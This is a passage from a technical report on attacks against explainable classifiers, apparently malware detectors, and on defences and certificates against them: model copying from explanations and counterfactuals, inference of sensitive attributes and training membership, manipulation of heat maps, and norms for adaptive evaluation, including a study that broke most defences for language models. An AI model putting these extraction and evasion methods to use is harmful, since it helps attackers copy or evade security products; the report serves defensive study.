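These results suggest that the defence failed. For the logistic regression on crops, hiding the edges cut Autolycus's agreement from 80.4% to 39.5%, but CUTPURSE then reached 91.6% without using any explanation. A vendor that had tested only the attack it knew about would have thought its model safe. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences whose designers had been misled in much the same way.

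But the explanation itself arguably leaked very little. Its marginal leakage depends on what the attacker can do without it. If the attacker has to keep stepping from each feature's current value, the edges add 9.4 points on continuous data. If the attacker can compute their own edges, using the service's whole explanation leaves them about one point worse off. The second comparison is the sensible one, since nothing stops an attacker from computing percentiles.

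Both readings are correct. The classifier is easy to copy, and its explanations are mostly not the reason. A vendor that considers only the first point will cut more out of its explanations, which makes them less useful to analysts and barely hinders the attacker. A vendor that considers both will look at how many queries it allows and whether it returns probabilities.

This argument doesn't hold for every explanation. Autolycus uses the explanation's weights only to choose features and ignores their sizes. Two exact SHAP explanations are enough to work out the weights of a classifier with a linear score, so the finding that SHAP didn't help applies only to one way of using it. Gradients also reveal information about the classifier that an attacker can't work out from his own data alone. Magara and colleagues limit their conclusion to the default settings of LIME and SHAP on tabular classifiers.

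### Censoring a sensitive feature

If a vendor hides one feature's SHAP credit by leaving its bar off the chart, analysts may still be able to recover it by subtraction. With (0, 0) as the background file, A has a score of 1.00 and credits of 0.505 and 0.495. An analyst who sees the score and the first credit can work out the second, because the credits must add up to the score minus a known base value.

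A stricter version leaves the feature out of the model. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) tests this with race and sex on four tabular datasets about people. The attacker collects the model's explanations for records of people whose race and sex he knows, trains a second model to predict race or sex from an explanation, and applies it to a stranger's explanation. The paper measures the attack's success with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found, and is 1 at best.

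While race and sex were still among the model's inputs, the explanations gave them away. On the data about reoffending, the attacker's F1 for race was between 0.95 and 1.00, depending on the explanation method, whereas an earlier attack that used only predictions had managed 0.69. After censoring, the results looked like this:

| Data | Race, from predictions | Race, from explanations | Sex, from predictions | Sex, from explanations |
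|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.90 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Reoffending | 0.64 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Law school | 0.96 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Credit cards | 0.81 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 |

Duddu and Boutet attribute the remaining leakage to proxies, other features that correlate with the missing one. In the census data, marital status and occupation could be proxies for sex. Duddu and Boutet conclude that censoring doesn't work, and they are right if the aim was to keep race and sex private.

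They also conclude that explanations are a stronger attack surface than predictions, but their results don't support this for the censored models. There, attacks using explanations clearly beat attacks using predictions only on the census data, by a few hundredths. Censoring seems to have removed most of what the explanations were adding, and the attacker could have obtained what was left from the predictions.

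Some of these scores may not reflect any inference. If 60% of people have the attribute, an attacker who answers "yes" for everyone gets an F1 of 0.75. For sex on the credit card data, the attacker's precision was 60% or 61% and the F1 was at most 0.74, about the same as answering "yes" for everyone would give.

An intrusion detector could have the same problem. If its vendor removes the field that records a machine's department, the servers the machine contacts may still reveal the department, whether or not the detector gives an explanation.

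### Perturbing the scores

Oksuz and colleagues describe a test by Yan and co-authors, whose attack trains a copy of an image classifier to match its verdicts and explanations without using real images. When the service perturbed its explanations, the copy's accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and by 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues take this as a sign that visibly perturbed explanations can still contain enough structure for copying.

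Perhaps, but the effect could also be this small because the explanations contributed little in the first place. Only a run without explanations can distinguish the two possibilities. In a related attack by Yan and co-authors, explanations added up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10, so it's more likely that the perturbed ones were still useful.

Perturbing a classifier's confidence scores instead of its explanations is no better. MemGuard does this to confuse attackers who want to know what the classifier was trained on. Liu and colleagues ran their explanation-guided attack against it, and the attack still rated a randomly chosen training image as more likely to be from the training set than a randomly chosen new image 87% to 89% of the time. The attack used the explanations, which MemGuard leaves unchanged.

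*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tests three defences against Duddu and Boutet's attack: training the model on synthetic records, adding noise during training, and adding noise to the model's explanations afterwards. In the best case, the risk fell by 49.47% without reducing the model's accuracy or the quality of its explanations.

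Adding noise during training lowered accuracy so much that any protection it gave is hard to count in its favor. On the census data, accuracy fell from 84.6% to about 76%, and 75.9% of the records belong to the larger class. On the reoffending data, it fell from 75.8% to between 63% and 66%, and the larger class makes up 63.5%. These models did about as well as one that always predicts the larger class, whose explanations would have little to leak and be of little use to anyone.

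### Returning private counterfactuals

Attackers can also copy a classifier from its counterfactuals. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, expected more realistic counterfactuals to yield better copies, so that vendors would have to trade realism for secrecy. Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, measured a trade-off of this kind. They trained a neural network that generates counterfactuals with differential privacy applied during training, at several levels of noise.

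The attacker knows nothing about the training data or the model's architecture. He submits random points, collects the verdicts and counterfactuals, and trains a small surrogate network on them. On a dataset of house prices, where the task is to predict whether a price is above the median and guessing gets 50%, the surrogate agreed with the model more often as the number of queries rose from 50 to 1,000.

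| Noise in the generator | Surrogate agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 70–80% |
| 0.1 | 60–78% |
| 0.5 | 62–75% |
| 0.9 | 50–72% |

The defence works against this attacker mostly by slowing him down. With the most noise, he reached 72% after 1,000 queries, slightly more than the 70% he reached after 50 queries with no noise. That may be enough for a vendor that counts queries.

Counterfactuals produced with the most noise would not be much use to the developer of a wrongly flagged program. Moving to the counterfactual raised the probability of the desired verdict by an average of 0.488 without noise, but by only 0.055 with the most noise, so most of the noisy counterfactuals can't have come close to changing a verdict. They were also less realistic, with the realism error rising from 0.113 to 1.116.

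The attack was also the same at every noise level. An attacker who knew about the noise could submit every counterfactual for a verdict, using one query each, and drop those that hadn't crossed the boundary. Or he could ignore the counterfactuals and learn from verdicts alone. No amount of noise can reduce agreement below the level he would reach with verdicts alone, unless he trains on the faulty counterfactuals. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which Oksuz and colleagues cite, private counterfactuals reduced agreement towards that level.

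### Closing the explanation service

The most severe defence, returning no explanations, stops attackers from reading them on the console but not from making their own. Yan and co-authors ran another attack against image classifiers that return no explanations. The attacker derived substitutes and kept part of the advantage that real explanations had given. Zhao and co-authors reconstructed private images from a classifier's predictions, and did better when they first built substitute explanations from an imitation of the classifier. Oksuz and colleagues cite both as evidence that attacks remain possible after the explanation endpoint is disabled. CUTPURSE doesn't need explanations.

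Closing the service forces an attacker who had been reading gradients to use extra queries to estimate them. This is a real burden against a detector with thousands of features, and a heavier one if the console shows only verdicts. Closing the service also prevents leaks from new reports, because the vendor no longer writes them. The attack by Luo and colleagues, for example, rebuilds a customer's input from the Shapley values in the customer's report, so it can't work without that report. Reports that customers have already stored or shared remain exposed.

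Hardening the explainer hurts analysts more than attackers. An attacker who can script a few thousand queries can still get an explanation by running LIME against the product, but an analyst with forty alerts to clear in a morning will not have time to.

Limiting queries is less drastic. But Aïvodji and co-authors, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, pointed out that copying a model from counterfactuals can take so few queries that it looks like ordinary use, and that an attacker can spread queries over several identities. Ransomware groups that already pose as legitimate companies to buy licences would find it easy to use several identities.

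### DeepLeak, and whether its attacker adapted

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) has the most encouraging results of any leakage defence. It hardens 15 explanation methods without changing the model, and reports 46.5% to 95% less leakage with an average loss of explanation utility of at most 3.3%. All the data were images.

The attacker sees only an image's explanation and tries to determine whether the image was in the training set. He trains an imitation of the model, collects the imitation's explanations of images it was and wasn't trained on, and trains an attack model to tell the two groups apart. Leakage is the share of training images he identifies while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the other images.

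Some explanation methods have adjustable settings, such as the number of patches into which LIME divides a picture. For these, the defence tests different values and keeps those that leak least and change the explanation least. For methods without such settings, it limits extreme scores, sets weak ones to zero and adds random noise.

| Explanation method | Images | Leakage before | Leakage after |
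|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| LIME | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 0.1% |
| SmoothGrad | CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | Traffic signs | 43.5% | 15.9% |
| Anchors (gives a rule instead of scores) | CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The attacker doesn't seem to have adapted. Both published procedures take a finished attack model as input and apply it to each hardened explanation, with no step that trains the model on hardened explanations. The model learned what ordinary explanations of training images look like and was then applied to explanations of a different kind.

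A defence can defeat an existing attack without reducing leakage. Suppose the attack model has learned that training images get longer bars than other images, and the vendor starts displaying 1 minus the length of every bar. The old attack model now ranks the images in exactly the wrong order, and its success drops to zero. The new bars still contain the same information, so an attacker who retrains the model on them regains all of its earlier success.

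DeepLeak's clipping, masking and noise destroy information, so they can't be reversed the way this change can. Some of the reduction in leakage would therefore probably survive retraining, but these results don't show how much.

Another of their experiments suggests that the attack model fails easily. When the attacker's imitation used a different architecture from the target (DenseNet161 instead of MobileNetV2), the attack on Grad-CAM++ fell from 6.7% to 0%, and the attack on an older method called Deconvolution fell from 16.1% to 0%. Because a mismatch in architecture can produce this result without any defence, a 0% result after hardening is weak evidence that the explanations have stopped leaking.

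In another respect, Ben Hmida and colleagues gave their attacker an advantage by letting him train his imitation of the target on images from the target's own training set. When he used separate images, his success rate fell from 10.3% to 4.6% with LIME and from 10.4% to 5.7% with SmoothGrad, but rose slightly with a few other methods. The results may therefore overstate how much a realistic attacker could learn before hardening and understate how much a competent one could learn afterward.

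The 3.3% also needs caution because "utility" here means stability, not fidelity. Ben Hmida and colleagues considered Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure but dropped it because its values varied wildly between methods. The stability measure they kept would give a perfect score to a console that shows (0.5, 0.5) for every file. A search that rewards low leakage and low movement can therefore favour explanations that contain less and less information. For plain gradients on CIFAR-100, movement fell by 98.7% after hardening, which counts as a gain in utility but might equally mean that the hardened explanations hardly depend on the image any more.

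The reported tests also use a single kind of attack. Liu and colleagues' attack needs only the order of the pixels, so an explanation with clipped, noisy scores might still guide it if the scores stay roughly in order. The attacker could also retrain his attack model with little effort by applying the published clipping, masking and noise to the explanations of the 20,000 images he has already used.

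## Guarantees that do not depend on the attacker's skill

A defence that survives every attack in an experiment may still fail against a better one, as happened to the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The bound on how far SHAP values can move when a score is steady is a small certificate, and it holds however skilled the attacker is. For the score max(x1, x2) with fixed background files, changing each feature by at most 0.01 moves each SHAP value by at most 0.02. The proof assumes that the attacker changes no feature by more than 0.01 and leaves the background files alone, so he can still exceed the bound by breaking either assumption. But a vendor can examine assumptions like these in advance, whereas it can't know how skilled an attacker will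 be.

### Hiding most of the file

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, reduce an explanation to a list of selected features, such as the quarter with the highest SHAP values, and blank out the rest of the input. They call the explanation stable if the classifier's verdict on those features stays the same no matter which others are revealed. In their opening example, an image classifier recognises a goldfish from the selected quarter of a photograph, but calls it an axolotl once one more patch is visible. Elsewhere, "stable" means that an explanation changes little under ordinary changes to the input.

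If an explanation selects k of n features, there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of the remaining features that could be revealed, too many to check individually. Multiplicative smoothing changes the classifier so that a short calculation covers them all.

1. **Mask at random.** Make copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability λ and is otherwise blank. Run the original classifier on the copies and average its class probabilities. This average is the new classifier.
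2. **Bound the change.** Revealing one more feature affects a copy only if the mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability λ. A class probability lies between 0 and 1, so the average moves by at most λ. Revealing r features moves it by at most λr.
3. **Work out the radius.** Let p₁ and p₂ be the averaged probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up on the selected features. Their gap shrinks by at most 2λr, so the verdict can't change as long as

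r ≤ (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ)

With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the radius is 2.4, so no two further features can change the verdict. Applying the same formula to the gap on the full input gives the number of features that someone can blank out without changing the verdict.

The gap can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). A certificate for even one feature requires λ to be at most 1/2, and λ = 1/8 allows a certificate for at most four features. Xue and colleagues divided each photograph into 64 patches, so four patches are 6% of the picture. When they searched for additions that changed the verdict, they often found none, even with up to half of the picture revealed. The certificates are therefore probably cautious, though a better search might have found smaller additions that changed the verdict.

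A low λ hides most of the input from the classifier, and the models lost accuracy as λ fell, even after extra training on masked inputs. ResNet50, a convolutional image network, lost the most, while two transformer models, one for images and one for text, lost less. Xue and colleagues call the loss small, but a later paper by some of the same researchers describes the compromises of such methods as aggressive.

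Averaging over copies that randomly drop features severely weakens a detector that raises an alarm on one strong sign. Suppose the rule is "flag if x1 or x2 is above 0.95" and the file is C = (0.99, 0.10). Only copies that keep x1 trigger the alarm, so the averaged score is λ, which must be at most 1/2 for a certificate to be possible. With λ = 1/4, even the file A = (1.00, 0.99), which has two strong signs, triggers the alarm in only 7 of 16 copies on average, so a majority vote lets the malware through. The vendor could lower the threshold, but C would still get no certificate, because the bound allows a change in one feature to remove its entire score, even though x1 is enough to flag C whatever x2 is. Detectors that spread their evidence over many features should lose less.

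### Revealing a feature is different from altering a file

The certificate covers only versions of one file in which each feature either has its true value or is blank, so it doesn't cover a file whose author changed a feature's value.

The two overlap in one case, where a feature records whether a program imports a certain function and 0 stands for both "absent" and "blank". Removing the import then has the same effect as blanking the feature, so the radius for the full input covers a malware author who removes a few imports. It doesn't cover one who adds imports, since no mask turns a 0 into a 1. Adding harmless imports to malware is usually easier than removing ones it needs.

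The explainer may also select different features for the altered file, and the proof does not limit this. The guarantee is therefore closer to fidelity than to robustness, since it means that the selected features are enough for the smoothed classifier to reach its verdict, with some margin.

### Random additions instead of the worst ones

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask how often the verdict survives a random addition of up to r features, and call this probability the stability rate. Estimating it takes only runs of the classifier on random additions. The number of runs depends on the precision wanted, not on the number of features or the type of model:

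N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

This many runs estimate the rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 185 runs estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The method works on unmodified boosted trees, without smoothing or loss of accuracy.

If none of 459 random additions changes the verdict, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of all additions would. Jin and colleagues also present this as a way to certify the stricter, worst-case property, but an adversary could deliberately choose an addition from that 1%. Their images have 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49. There are 10,879 ways to reveal up to two of the others, so up to 108 of them could still change the verdict. The guarantee is therefore for honest readers, who don't choose additions in order to change the verdict.

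The experiments used 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets. The estimates stayed informative at sizes where the worst-case certificates guaranteed nothing, even when additions covered more than half of the picture. On image models, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher stability rates than those from gradient methods, but on the text model the methods were hard to tell apart.

Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, often improved the rate and largely preserved accuracy. One reason the rate improved, according to the theory, is that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the classifier's rate by λ.

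### Noise that certifies the explanation itself

To limit what an attacker can do by altering an input, the proof has to cover changed values. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, do this for the list of the k most important pixels in an image, using a tool from privacy research. Differential privacy requires that the output of a randomised computation look nearly the same if one ingredient changes slightly. The Rényi version measures how far apart two output distributions P and Q are by

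D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E over Q of (P/Q)^α, with α > 1

which is zero when they are identical. The method adds random noise to the image many times, explains each noisy copy with the plain gradient, replaces the scores with points according to rank, and averages the points. For two images at most L apart in a straight line and normal noise with standard deviation σ, the noisy copies differ by at most αL²/(2σ²) on this measure. Nothing computed from the copies can be easier to tell apart than the copies themselves, so the limit carries over to the ranked explanations. A second theorem states how large the difference must be before a given share of the top k can change.

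For the score max(x1, x2) at file A, with σ = 0.1 and one point for the top feature, the averages are 0.528 for x1 and 0.472 for x2. The theorems then guarantee that x1 stays first if the file moves by less than 0.0056. The true limit is 0.0071, the distance from A to the line x1 = x2, so the certificate is fairly tight. But the averages are the same as SmoothGrad's and have the same error of 0.67 against the gradient, so the certificate doesn't remove the loss of fidelity.

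In the experiments on photographs of everyday objects, the attacker could change each pixel by up to a set amount. The table gives the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed in the top group.

| Largest change per pixel | Share kept in the test attack | Share guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| 0.03 | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| 0.04 | 62.8% | 27.1% |

Liu and colleagues tested their method on images altered to attack the plain gradient, so the attack was oblivious to their defence. An adaptive attacker might do much better at 0.04, but could not push the share below 27.1%. Strictly, that floor holds for the average over infinitely many noisy copies, and the experiments used 50. They also report that their explanations were more accurate than an earlier certified method's, but they measured accuracy by how many top pixels lay on the labelled object, which tests plausibility rather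 than faithfulness.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee for each pixel and for any attribution method. On every noisy copy, they mark a pixel as important if it ranks in the top K%. If it gets the same mark on more than a share τ of the copies, no alteration shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

can change the mark, where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability τ. Otherwise the pixel gets no guarantee. At file A, noise of σ = 0.01 puts x1 first in 76% of copies. With τ = 0.75 and enough copies, this certifies x1's place for any change shorter than 0.0067. With σ = 0.1 the share is only 53%, and the method abstains.

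Their main setting, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, gives R = 0.10. The images contain 150,528 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker within this limit can change one value by 0.1 or every value by about 0.00026. Changing every value by 8/255, as the CIFAR-10 attackers could, would be more than 100 times the limit on images of this size.

Certification rates varied widely across the 12 explanation methods. At the level of input pixels, Integrated Gradients had almost none certified, while RISE, which averages over random masks, had the most. Plain gradients taken at the network's last layer had nearly all of theirs certified, but only because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four pictures arranged in a grid, these gradients pointed to the right picture no more often than chance.

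### Whose data the noise protects

The word "privacy" in the Rényi method's name can mislead a vendor. Ordinary differential privacy compares two training sets that differ in one record, whereas Liu and colleagues compare two nearby images. Their noise makes it hard to tell which of two almost identical inputs produced one noisy explanation. The published explanation averages many noisy copies, which cancels the noise and weakens even this protection. Someone reading the explanation of a customer's file can still learn roughly what was in the file.

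The method doesn't hide the classifier either. It adds noise to the input and leaves the weights unchanged, so the average accurately describes how the classifier behaves over a neighbourhood. The average can therefore help someone copy the classifier, as SmoothGrad did.

Protecting training records requires adding noise during training. Explanations computed from the finished model carry the same guarantee for those records, because no later processing can weaken it. But Cresswell points out that the guarantee doesn't cover the file being explained. Protecting that file as well requires adding noise to the explanation. He also cites a study that found severe losses of explanation fidelity after private training across many kinds of model and data. Private training doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, either.

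### Exposing the features an attacker changed

The certificates for altered inputs assume that the attacker tries to change the explanation without changing the verdict. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves a guarantee against an attacker who changes the verdict and tries to keep his changes out of the explanation.

Their method applies to classifiers that decide by vote. The classifier looks at many random subsets of k features out of d, with the rest blank, and the most common verdict wins. A feature's credit is

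credit of feature i = (1/d) · (share of subsets containing i that vote for the winning verdict)

The credits sum to the winner's share of the votes and rank features in the same order as Shapley values for the voting classifier. Computing them takes about 0.03 seconds because the votes already exist.

An altered feature can affect only the subsets that contain it. To flip the verdict, the attacker must change the votes of many of those subsets, and each changed vote adds to the credit of the altered features. Suppose a detector has five features and each votes alone, four for "malicious" and one for "harmless". An attacker who can alter two features must change both their votes, which makes the count three to two for "harmless". The three features that voted "harmless" then get equal credit and the other two get none, so the top three must include both altered features. The theorem gives,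 in general, the smallest number of altered features that must appear among the top e when the attacker can alter at most T.

Wang and Jia tested the certificates on film reviews and news articles, taking 10,000 subsets with 80% of the words hidden in each, at 99% confidence. The share of altered words proven to be in the list rose with the list's length and fell as the attacker could alter more words. In separate tests with real attacks on film reviews, deleting the 10% of words that the method ranked highest changed 98% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values. The comparison favours their method because they computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier rather than the vote. Computing them for the vote could take over a million runs per text.

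A limit on the number of altered features suits malware better than a limit on the distance between images. It can still underestimate the attacker, since one edit, such as compressing the whole program, can change hundreds of features at once. The guarantee also applies only when the attack changes the verdict, so it does not cover an attacker who leaves the alarm in place but corrupts its explanation. When malware passes as harmless, analysts have no alarm to investigate, so the list would mostly help after they had learned of the attack some other way.

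### Proof that the vendor ran the right computation

A dishonest vendor can leave the file unaltered and run a different model for the explanation. ExpProof, by Yadav and colleagues, prevents this by proving that a LIME explanation came from the model the vendor committed to. The commitment is a short string that fixes the model's weights. Each explanation comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the customer that the computation on those weights was correct and reveals nothing else about them.

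LIME's result depends on which altered copies it draws. To stop the vendor from picking convenient copies, the protocol derives them from two random numbers, one the vendor committed to beforehand and one from the customer. Proving every step of LIME's fitting would be slow, so the proof shows only that the final coefficients are close to the best possible ones. The figures below are for small neural networks, with 300 altered copies per explanation.

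| Version of LIME | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Centred on the nearest point with a different verdict | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |

At the standard rate, proofs for forty alerts would take the 64-processor test server about 47 minutes. The tested networks had two layers of 16 units, the random forests had five or six trees, and the data had 14 to 23 features about people's income and credit. Converting the networks' weights to a form the proof system accepts lowered accuracy by about 1%. A commercial detector has thousands of features and far more trees, so these tests don't show how long a proof for one would take.

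The main gap, which Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, is that a vendor can train a model to give biased verdicts with innocent-looking explanations, commit to it, and prove every explanation correct. Closing this gap would take a proof that the vendor trained the model properly, which they leave to other work.

A correct explanation still gives an attacker information, and the protocol also treats the model's architecture as public. Knowing the architecture could help someone copy the model, since Milli and colleagues found that gradients were of little use when the copy had the wrong architecture.

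### A limit on leakage for any attacker

An elementary argument does limit marginal leakage whatever the attacker's skill. Suppose a console gives one of eight reasons with each alarm, such as "suspicious imports". An attacker who can't see the reason can guess it and carry on as if he had read it, and he guesses right one time in eight. So the best attacker without reasons succeeds at least one-eighth as often as the best attacker who reads one. If the explanations he reads could take at most 2ᵇ forms in total, then

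chance of success with explanations ≤ 2ᵇ · (best chance of success without them)

If an attacker's best chance of recovering a secret was 0.1%, seeing one reason raises it by a factor of at most eight, to 0.8%. After four alarms the factor is 4,096, which puts the limit above 100% and makes the bound useless. A single full attribution has the same effect. The guarantee is therefore useful only when explanations are coarse and queries are few.

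| Guarantee | Fidelity | Robustness | Leakage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking, by Xue and colleagues | Selected features suffice for the smoothed classifier | Covers removed features, not other changes | None | Accuracy, and 64 runs per verdict |
| Random additions, by Jin and colleagues | Selected features suffice for most random additions | None | None | A few hundred runs per explanation |
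| Rényi-based noise, by Liu and colleagues | None | Part of the top-k list survives small changes | None | Fidelity to the gradient, and 50 explanations per image |
| Pixel certificates, by Anani and colleagues | None | Certified pixels keep their marks under very small changes | None | 100 explanations per image, and many pixels uncertified |
| Voting on subsets, by Wang and Jia | Same ranking as Shapley values of the vote | Some altered features must appear if the verdict flips | None | A classifier that votes, and 10,000 runs per certificate |
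| Private training | None | None | Training records only | Accuracy, and often fidelity |
| ExpProof, by Yadav and colleagues | LIME ran correctly on the committed model | Against a vendor that swaps models, not against altered files | The proof reveals no weights, but the explanation still leaks | Over a minute per explanation, for small models |
| Few possible explanations | None | None | Limits every attacker for a few queries | Very coarse explanations |

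## What should count as a defense that holds

No certificate yet covers fidelity, robustness and leakage together, so a vendor that promises all three must support part of that promise with experiments. Buyers have reason to distrust those experiments, since Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, nearly all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own designers.

The nine requirements below are this report's own synthesis, not an established standard. Each responds to a past failure, and several come from norms in neighbouring fields. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an evaluation is convincing only if the attacker knows the defence's design and has ample computing power. They adapted their attacks to 12 defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attacks had almost never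 worked in most of the original evaluations. Oksuz and colleagues propose ten reporting rules for studies of leakage. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, criticise evaluations that use weak attacks, report averages that hide the most exposed records, or omit comparisons with practical forms of differential privacy. Each of these norms addresses one kind of attack, but a vendor that explains its verdicts faces several kinds at once.

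### A claim that an attack could refute

The claim "privacy-preserving explanations" is too vague to test. Oksuz and colleagues want a vendor to name the asset it protects and the way it stops explanations from reaching the attacker. MemGuard, for instance, protects confidence scores, but an attacker can still use explanations.

The claim should also specify what attackers know and how much they can do. Nasr and colleagues separate attackers who can inspect the whole model, attackers who can submit inputs and see scores, and attackers who see only the final output. For a detector sold under licence, a testable claim might be: "A customer who knows how the explainer works, sees the scores and explanations, and submits at most 1,000 files cannot build a copy that agrees with the classifier on 90% of new files."

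If the console shows several outputs, the tester has to attack them together. Hiding one feature's SHAP credit does not protect it when the console also shows the score, because a reader can recover the credit by subtraction.

### Attacks on the finished explainer

A tester should first check that the attack works on an undefended model. Hahnemann and colleagues tried the obvious attack for changing a model's verdict on an image while keeping the heat map the same, and 62.8% of the undefended model's verdicts stayed correct. A better attack left none correct. Anyone who tested a defence with the obvious attack would have credited it with saving verdicts that the attack couldn't change anyway.

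The attack then has to run against everything the vendor ships, including any smoothing, rounding or noise, since these steps can stop a weak attack but not a stronger one. Suppose a console rounds SmoothGrad's credits to one decimal. Tiny changes to file A = (1.00, 0.99) don't alter the displayed (0.5, 0.5), so an attack that follows the slope of the displayed numbers finds a slope of zero and fails. An attack that follows the unrounded credits doesn't have this problem. Tramèr and colleagues describe general ways to get around such steps. If a step has no useful slope, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing which way to move. If a step is random, the attacker averages the slope over many draws. If slopes don't help at all, as with boosted trees, the attacker can use search methods that need only the classifier's outputs.

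The attack must also optimise the right quantity. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations maximised a quantity that could reach its limit without the classifier being fooled. This mistake is easy to make with explanations. If analysts read the order of the bars, an attack that maximises straight-line distance may change the bars' lengths a great deal without changing their order.

An attack's default settings are a poor guide to its strength. In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), a study of attacks on image classifiers, the attack that performed better with default settings was often beaten by another that had been adapted. Testers should therefore keep adding steps and trying new settings until neither improves the attack. A defence also shouldn't count as secure just because breaking it takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues don't accept a defence that a cluster of GPUs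 can break in a day.

A tester who runs several attacks should score each file by the attack that does best on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Suppose two attacks each fool the explainer on 50 of 100 files. Reporting only one attack's result would give a success rate of 50%. If the two attacks succeed on different files, an attacker who tries both fools the explainer on all 100.

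A defence needs a new adaptive attack after any change, because an adaptive attack takes the *current* defence into account. AmI's defenders instead tested a new setting on images that an attack had selected to beat the old one.

### More than one goal

A defense can stop the attack it was designed for and fail against a similar one. Hahnemann and colleagues trained an explanation-aware version of TRADES on attacks that keep the verdict but push the heat map toward a chosen target, and it stopped almost all of them. They then let the attacker change the verdict and push the heat map as far as possible in any direction. The explanation-aware version's heat maps moved by 0.068, more than twice as far as with plain TRADES (0.029), and only 3% of its verdicts stayed correct.

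For manipulation, a reasonable minimum is to cover the five attacker goals in their study. One is to change the verdict while keeping the explanation. The other four are to alter the explanation, with or without a chosen target, while either keeping or changing the verdict. For leakage, the attacker's goals are to copy the classifier, identify training files, reconstruct someone's input, and learn how to evade detection.

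The tester doesn't need to try every target explanation. Hahnemann and colleagues trained models against attacks that highlight the left half of the heat map, then attacked them with the right half as the target, and vice versa. In every combination, at most 1% of the manipulated explanations came close to their target. They tested this only for attacks that also change the verdict, on models trained against such attacks.

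### One setting, and something to compare it with

A vendor should measure fidelity, robustness and leakage on the same version of the product. Otherwise, it could truthfully report that SmoothGrad has an error of 0.34 at A with little noise, and that its explanation changes by 0.08 between A and the neighbouring file B = (0.99, 1.00) with a lot of noise. No explainer can achieve both figures at once for this pair of files.

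The choice of distance measure can also make a product look better than it is. Hahnemann and colleagues measured how far each defence moved the explanations of clean images. ATEX moved them more than plain adversarial training (PGD-AT) by mean squared difference (0.050 against 0.044), but kept them closer to the originals by correlation (0.760 against 0.727). A vendor should choose its measure of fidelity before the test, explain why it suits the analyst's question, and not present drift as fidelity.

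Three comparisons protect against empty successes:

- **A constant explanation** is perfectly robust and leaks nothing, so a hardened explainer has to beat it on fidelity. At A, SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 barely does, with an error of 0.67 against 0.71. At C = (0.99, 0.10), a file with one strong sign, SmoothGrad is essentially exact while the constant is still wrong by 0.71. The comparison should therefore include files near a boundary between features and files far from one.
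- **No explanation** shows how well attackers, and analysts, do without help.
- **Plain adversarial training** is the simplest way to harden a model, and it protected heat maps better than ATEX, CRC and most of the explanation-aware methods. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

Defenses against training-data leakage should be compared with differentially private training instead of adversarial training, since Aerni and colleagues criticize evaluations for avoiding comparisons with differentially private methods. Boosted trees need their own version of each baseline.

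### The unlucky file and the exposed record

An attack's average accuracy can be close to chance even when one customer has lost all privacy. Privacy researchers illustrate this with a deliberately terrible mechanism called "name and shame", which picks a training record at random and publishes it. Suppose there are 10,000 training records, and an attacker labels the published one as a training record and everything else as new. On a balanced test, the attacker is right 50.005% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

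The usual fix is to report how many training records an attack identifies at a low false-alarm rate. Oksuz and colleagues recommend rates of 1% and, if the sample allows, 0.1% or lower. The sample is often too small for this. With 1,000 files from outside the training set, a rate of 0.1% rests on a single false alarm. Even this measure fails on the example, where the attacker identifies 0.01% of the records with no false alarms. Aerni and colleagues therefore audit the records most at risk. For a malware vendor, these might be the only sample of a rare family, or a file that one customer shared in confidence.

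If an attack selects which records to target, the tester should report what share of records it covers and how it selects them. Oksuz and colleagues discuss an attack that gains precision by targeting only records predicted to be easy, so its success rate applies only to those records.

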